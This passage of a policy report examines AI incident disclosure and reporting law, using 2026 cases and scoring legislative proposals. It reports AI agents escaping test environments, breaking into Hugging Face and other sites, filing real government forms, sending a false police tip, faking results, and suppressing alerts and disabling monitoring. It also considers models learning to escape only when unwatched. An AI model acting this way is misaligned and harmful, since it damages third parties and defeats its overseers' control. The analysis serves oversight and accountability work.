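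This time the company did know about the incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The website's public logs gave the researchers independent evidence of this, since they showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen its investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report.

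That is a fair reason to leave the website out of one report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere. According to PYMNTS, the company's other explanation is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. About two weeks later, a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed in August, EU officials already knew about the incident, and the public didn't because no one had published the report. If it filed after the Reuters story, the officials may have learned of the incident from the news. The Commission could have settled this by releasing the filing date, without revealing the report's contents.

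Even with the date, it might be unclear whether the report was late, because the EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. TNW points out that nobody has shown measurable harm from the takeover.

The wiki's moderator, who was outside OpenAI, had been deleting the agents' pages since June, more than two months before the activity became news. The moderator apparently treated the pages as clutter.

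Volunteers then looked for more cases, and by 10 September one group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the new sites they couldn't tell which company was running the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German site. Outsiders can therefore show that an incident happened without knowing which company didn't report it.

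### Visa forms and a police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website when it should have used a practice copy. The model filed one in May and 19 in August, and the government had processed none of them when the mistake came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department said its systems were never compromised.

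Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report it.

Both government offices already had the evidence, since the first visa application had been in the State Department's system since May and the police had held the tip since July. But a false tip looks much the same whether a person or a model sent it, so neither office had any particular reason to report an AI incident. Hugging Face, which specialises in AI, did much better. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions before announcing that an agent was responsible.

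### The dates side by side

| Incident | When it happened | When the company detected it | When an authority was told | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July, after irregular signs from 8 May | 19 July, linked to the victim on 20 July | European Commission, 20 or 21 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
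| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | European Commission, 24–30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: outside systems | Not given | Not given | Not given | By early September | Meta |
| OpenAI: German website | From May | Weeks before 4 September | European Commission, date withheld | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Not given | US government, date not given | Early October | Anthropic |
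| Anthropic: police tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Early October | Anthropic |

In the two Anthropic cases with full dates, most of the delay came before detection. The April intrusion went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic then published within a week. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, but a shorter legal deadline would have saved a few days at most, because the deadline runs from discovery. In the German website case, at least several weeks passed after OpenAI knew, so a firm deadline could have shortened the delay if the law covered the event.

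Anthropic's first disclosure is a partial exception to the idea that companies disclose only when they expect to get caught. The victims hadn't noticed, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time. But it published nine days after OpenAI, when other companies and researchers had begun looking for similar cases, and it would have looked much worse if somebody else had found out later.

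The table contains only incidents that became public, so it can't show how common incidents are or which developer is safest. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One finds eight and publishes six, while the other finds two and publishes one. The first would look six times as dangerous, although it did better at finding and publishing them. Anthropic accounts for half the rows above, and it also carried out a large review and published what it found.

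Any average delay calculated from these dates would also be too short, because the incidents with the longest delays are still hidden and aren't in the table.

The incidents that came to light also depended on what people searched for. After the Hugging Face incident, companies and volunteers looked for agents that had reached the internet without permission, and mostly found those. Nobody has described a similar search for, say, models that gave dangerous advice to staff inside a company. The method described earlier for estimating missed incidents from two overlapping lists wouldn't work here, because it needs two sources that find incidents independently, and one disclosure set off most of these searches.

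Other counts suggest that the table is far from complete. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations, Duball reports. The notices also covered cases where agents might have disrupted a website, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a reader who took the July statement as a final count would have been badly wrong.

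The notices have another effect. Each of the 100 recipients can now speak publicly, so OpenAI no longer controls whether those incidents come out.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI and had subpoenaed it by 2 October. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports for the Associated Press that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and of deceiving people about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

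Neither accusation depends on a missed incident report, which fits Snow's view that SB 53 didn't require one. The case may therefore never settle what the law's reporting duty covers.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawsuit built partly on voluntary disclosures makes disclosing riskier, and other developers will notice. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. But staying silent would also have been risky for OpenAI, because Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to the company.

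Openness had consequences for Anthropic too. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the company's reports about government systems led the White House to demand that all AI developers disclose incidents. Members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local wrote in September. Duball describes reports from the end of that month that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

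European officials said in July only that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The Commission may first have to show that the reporting duty applied. TNW notes that the duty begins once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. If the duty doesn't cover internal models, a company could lawfully tell the Commission nothing about its most capable systems.

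## Proposals for AI incident reporting, tested

The public learned of the 2026 incidents from outside researchers, the AI companies themselves, a victim and a government evaluator, not through any reporting law. Zaheed Kara makes this point in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief for the AI governance research group GovAI, and concludes that the existing laws have important gaps. Researchers, legislators and companies have proposed ways to fill them. Most would lead to more reports, but few would help outsiders interpret a missing one.

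### Near misses and vague thresholds

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the more serious cases.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
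7. Make developers plan how to fix what failed, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions that Anthropic found in its own tests. They would also make a lack of reports more suspicious. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an AI developer that averages one harmful incident every 20 years would have about 15 near misses a year. If these occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about one in three million, so a developer that reported none almost certainly hadn't looked or hadn't told anyone. Even with only 50 near misses for each harmful event, the chance would be about 8%. Polio officers reason the same way when a region finds too few cases of paralysis.

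The reasoning fails if companies can decide for themselves what counts as reportable. Wei and Heim describe car makers that answered the US safety regulator's questions by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles over the problem the regulator had raised. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

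GovAI's fourth recommendation would make second reporters more useful, because the volunteers who traced agent activity to at least 14 websites mostly couldn't tell which company ran the agents. Officials need records to prove that a developer lied when it claimed to have had no incidents during a year, and the fifth recommendation would help with that. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep or what investigation follows.

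None of the seven recommendations would let the public see who owes a report or whether it has arrived, and none would require organizations to confirm when they have no incidents to report.

### Claims made before release

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents by the claims a developer makes about its model, rather than by a fixed list. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the model and require changes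 from every developer whose models have the same weakness.

Ortega takes the scheme from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where the rules define incidents clearly and include events that cause no harm.

If developers published their cases, outsiders would know in advance what should trigger a report. Suppose a university team shows that a model can help a beginner exploit a flaw, contradicting a claim in the model's case. The team can send its result to the developer and know that a report is due the next day. Few other proposals would let an outsider establish so easily that a report is due, but this works only for published cases, because outsiders can't match an event to a claim they haven't read.

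Developers would also write their own claims, so a developer that claimed less would have fewer incidents under the scheme. The scheme starts when a model is publicly released, so it would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write cases covering internal use.

### Wider rules in California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in November the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a further proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

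A wider definition can make a missing report much more informative. In the earlier example, only one serious loss of control in ten met California's definition, so a year without a report lowered the estimated chance of such an event from 20% to 18.4%, even with perfect compliance and full publication. If the definition covered half of these events, the estimate would fall to 11.1%. The public would get little of this benefit under California's current rules, though, because the state publishes only anonymous yearly totals.

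Singer, Ziosi and colleagues focus on implementing California's existing law, SB 53. They describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies and governments that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies manage their own risks and disclose what they find, and officials verify it. The Carnegie report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and it describes how to sort that information as one of the early choices that will matter for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Without nil returns, officials there will learn very little from an empty incident file.

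### Reports from everyone

Dixon and Frase wrote *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), before any American state had an AI incident reporting law. The paper recommends running three reporting channels at once. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. A central framework would set minimum requirements for all three, and an independent board would investigate the serious cases.

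CSET argues that each reporting channel fails on its own. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the US government had already moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in some areas. CSET also recommends exploring automated data collection, which could catch incidents that people miss.

Of the five tests, the hybrid does best on the fourth, because victims and bystanders could report what a developer didn't. But they may not think to tell the government. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a public authority. An AI regulator that wants to hear from the public may therefore have to collect complaints from the companies that received them.

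Wei and Heim don't recommend any single system. The nine industries they cover are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Besides the dimensions mentioned in the first section, they compare each system's goal, the type of incident it covers and how close an event must come to causing harm. They find that systems rarely succeed both at helping people learn from incidents and at holding companies responsible. An engineer will tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell someone who can impose a fine. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal.

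This probably explains why so few proposals mention nil returns, which are forms stating that nothing happened. Engineers learn nothing from them, and they are useful only for checking whether a company did its duty.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a month later that one of the sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new wording on containing models. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee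 this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred.

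The bill doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that Congress write this interpretation into the text. If that interpretation is right, and if the knowledge of OpenAI's internal team counted, a report on the agents that reached the internet in May would have been due by about the end of that month, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

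The post also describes a cause of missing reports that no reporting law can fix. A developer under pressure to report every escape may train its models to stop escaping. The training could succeed, or it could teach the models to try to escape only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports either way.

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act would do the most to show the public who must report. It would create a public list of developers, although that list would have two gaps.

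| Kind of developer | Threshold | Must report incidents | On the public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Yes | Once it registers |
| Very large | The same, with $5 billion and $10 billion | Yes | Once it registers |

A well-funded company with no revenue would owe incident reports from the start of its first large training run, but would never appear on the list. The Canary Institute wants to extend the list to these companies. The list also names only developers that have filed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls it a registry "of filed developers". A large company that illegally failed to register would therefore be missing, just like a small one that didn't have to register.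 Outsiders couldn't easily tell which kind of company was missing, since private companies seldom publish what they spend on AI. The department could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, so regulation could reduce the number of companies covered.

The federal bill would penalize concealment far more heavily than California's SB 53. Both set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but the federal bill would count each day as a new violation. If officials discovered a missing report after 100 days, the fine could reach $100 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be up to $10 million, compared with up to $100,000 under SB 53.

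The public would still see very little. Incident reports would be confidential, and the department would send Congress and the president only anonymous yearly totals, starting in January 2028. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter said that an incident like the Hugging Face attack "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A developer could also postpone its public report on a new model if it released the model confidentially for security reasons.

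The independent assessments required of very large developers at least every six months would be more useful to outsiders. The Canary Institute estimates that this requirement would cover roughly five developers. Each would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving an assessment, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so anyone could notice a missing one. The assessor would certify that the report omits nothing material and describe any material limit on its access. The department would set minimum requirements for the assessments and could presumably require each assessor to state whether it had found an incident that the developer should have reported. The bill would then come close to requiring a nil return, without another vote in Congress.

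According to the Canary Institute, the department could not subpoena witnesses or documents after receiving an incident report. The post compares this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. In 2022 the government set up a similar board to investigate cyberattacks, but by executive order rather than by law. It disbanded the board in January 2025, partway through an investigation.

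The bill would also override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would no longer have to file the same report several times, but outsiders could no longer compare the states' totals. The Canary Institute notes that the bill doesn't make this override depend on the new federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down only those duties, developers might not have to report to anyone, and outsiders could infer nothing from a missing report.

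### A duty that nearly always applies

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill is broader. Moran described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), dates from June, before the Hugging Face attack. It would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department on any of the following:

- a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission
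- theft of a model's weights, or a serious attempt at it
- a capability that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction
- a model that can greatly speed up AI research, where this could seriously affect national security or public safety
- a near miss that only luck kept from becoming one of these, if it would have posed a serious risk

Most leading developers would probably have something to report every year. Suppose 95% of them do, and they report it 90% of the time. A silent developer then has a 66% chance of having broken the law:

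0.095 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095) = 66%

If only 20% had something to report, at the same compliance rate, the chance would be 2.4%. A very broad duty to report therefore works a little like a nil return, because it leaves few innocent reasons for not reporting.

Only the government could draw this conclusion, because the bill exempts the reports from public-records laws and does not provide for a published count. The department would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. That would make it harder for an official to suppress an alarming report.

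The bill fixes two smaller weaknesses. Developers would have to state when they discovered the problem, so officials could tell whether a report was late. The department could also inspect records and issue subpoenas. But the public might not know which developers had to report, because the department would designate them through regulations that could describe them without naming them.

### What aviation protects, and why

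Moran's bill also contains the strongest protection for companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it. No government could use the information to regulate or penalise that developer, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. A court could still hold the developer liable on evidence from other sources.

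The idea comes from aviation. Since 1975, American pilots, controllers and others have sent over two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim credit these protections for much of the system's success, and note that the system has produced information no other source provided.

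In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to find later.

Legal protection could make developers more willing to report incidents, as the concealment inequality from the section on legal duties shows. The maximum fine under Moran's bill is $2 million a day, so hiding an incident for 100 days with a 10% chance of detection carries an expected fine of up to $20 million. A developer that would lose $30 million by reporting in public would stay silent, but it would report if confidentiality and protection from lawsuits cut that loss to $6 million.

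This is a serious argument that anyone who wants every report published should answer, but secrecy does less harm in aviation than it would in AI. People find out about an airliner crash without a pilot's confidential report, and airlines must separately report certain accidents. The confidential system adds detail to a record that is already fairly complete. An AI agent can break into a company without the company noticing, as Anthropic's review showed, so a confidential report may be the only record of what happened.

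The aviation system also protects individuals, who fear for their licences and jobs, while the AI bills would protect companies. Wei and Heim found little research on whether confidentiality affects how companies comply with mandatory reporting. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part in an attempt to copy the system for American railways. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to take part. Competition makes them reluctant to share information, and they lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

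### Publishing that a report exists

An authority can protect a report's contents and still publish the fact that it received the report. The example below illustrates what this might achieve, using the first section's assumptions that a developer has a 20% chance of an incident and an 80% chance of detecting one if it happens. The reporting rates are guesses about how companies might react to each rule.

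| What the authority publishes | Share of detected incidents reported | Share of all incidents officials hear about | Public's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole report | 40% | 32% | 14.5% |
| Only the name of the company that filed | 75% | 60% | 9.1% |
| Nothing | 90% | 72% | 20% |

Publishing only the name is best for the public here, and officials lose fairly little. Full publication is worse even for the public because it deters so many reports. But if publishing the name deterred companies just as much, the middle row would be no better than the first. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect for AI developers.

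A draft known as SAFE takes a middle position, keeping reports confidential at first but making them public within 30 days. Outsiders would have to wait a month before they could infer anything from a missing report. After that, they could infer as much as under full publication, but companies would be no more candid, since a month's delay does little for a company that fears a lawsuit.

### When only five companies file

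Publishing an anonymous total sounds safer than publishing names. With very few companies, it may not be.

Suppose five developers must each file an annual return stating whether they had an incident. The authority publishes the names of the developers that filed and the total number that reported an incident. Assume that all five file, and that the rates of forgetting and false returns are the same as in the first section.

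From the names alone, the public can see that every developer filed the form, but the estimate for each developer barely changes, from 20% to 19%. The total adds much more information. If it is zero, as it would be in about half of such years, the estimate for every developer falls to 7.1%, the same as if each had published its own nil return.

If the total is one, the estimate for all five rises to 25.7%:

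1/5 + 4/5 × 7.1% = 25.7%

Four of them signed a nil return and deserve 7.1%, so each has a reason to announce that the report wasn't theirs. Once all four have done so, everyone knows who filed it. This is unraveling again, and it defeats anonymity without a leak. A developer that expects this will treat an anonymous report as a public one, and may not file it. Rivals also know more than the public from the start, because each knows what it filed.

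If six of an industry's fifty developers each filed a report, the other 44 would all have to say they hadn't before outsiders could identify the six. Frontier AI has far fewer developers, so fewer companies would have to do so.

The authority could forbid developers to publish their own returns, but a ban on truthfully saying "we had no incidents" would be hard to defend in an American court. It could publish a combined total for several years, but that would be less useful. A better remedy is to include near misses. If each of the five developers has about 15 a year, publishing the total of 75 wouldn't expose any of them, because none could credibly claim to have had zero. The authority could then publish the number of near misses each year and hold back the details of the few serious incidents for longer.

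### Deposits and private exchanges

Two other ideas rely less on fines. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. For a mandatory scheme, it suggests protecting developers from liability for what they report.

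The deposit could solve the problem that ruined the arms register, where governments stopped sending nil returns because they gained nothing by filing. Suppose a developer deposits $40 million and, over five years, gets back $2 million for each quarter in which it files a signed return. It would be unlikely to forget, so a missing return would be a strong sign of trouble. To deter false returns as well, the scheme would have to let the authority keep the rest of the deposit when it caught one. The proposal doesn't tie the payments to nil returns, but it easily could.

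The leading companies already have a private agreement, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) starts from the need to get timely, usable information "to the right sets of actors".

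That aim is sensible for stopping an attack in progress, but people outside the exchange still can't tell whether a quiet year means that members had nothing to share or had stopped sharing. The members are also each other's main rivals, so if Ding's model is right, an advanced developer would hesitate to tell them about a dangerous new capability.

### Scores for the proposals

The table covers each proposal's main recommendations or, for the bills, their text. As in the earlier table of laws, "Partly" in the last column means that nobody has to make a statement, but a false one could bring a penalty.

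| Proposal | Public knows who must report | Uneventful period declared | Fact of filing public | Someone else reports | False "nothing happened" punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's hybrid | No | No | No | Yes: volunteers and the public | No |
| GovAI's seven recommendations | No | No | No | Partly: investigators, and victims who can identify the agent | No, but kept data would help prove it |
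| Carnegie on SB 53 | Partly: coverage is a choice for the state | No | No, only SB 53's yearly totals | Partly: officials verify claims | Partly |
| Ortega's security cases | Partly: companies that release frontier models | No | No | Partly: outside findings can trigger a report | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly: large developers that register | No | No | Partly: assessors and the public | Partly |
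| AI Incident Reporting Act | Partly: if the regulations name them | No | No, only Congress is told | No | Partly |
| IAPS deposits | No | No, but payments could depend on it | No | No | No, but forfeiture could do it |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | No | No | No | No | No |

Wei and Heim's framework isn't in the table because it describes options without recommending any. None of the proposals in the table meets the second test, requiring a nil return for incidents, or the third, making public that a named company has filed a report. These two tests are the easiest to meet. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Adding a line to that summary stating whether a critical safety incident had occurred would meet the second test, and publishing a list of the summaries received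 would come close to meeting the third.
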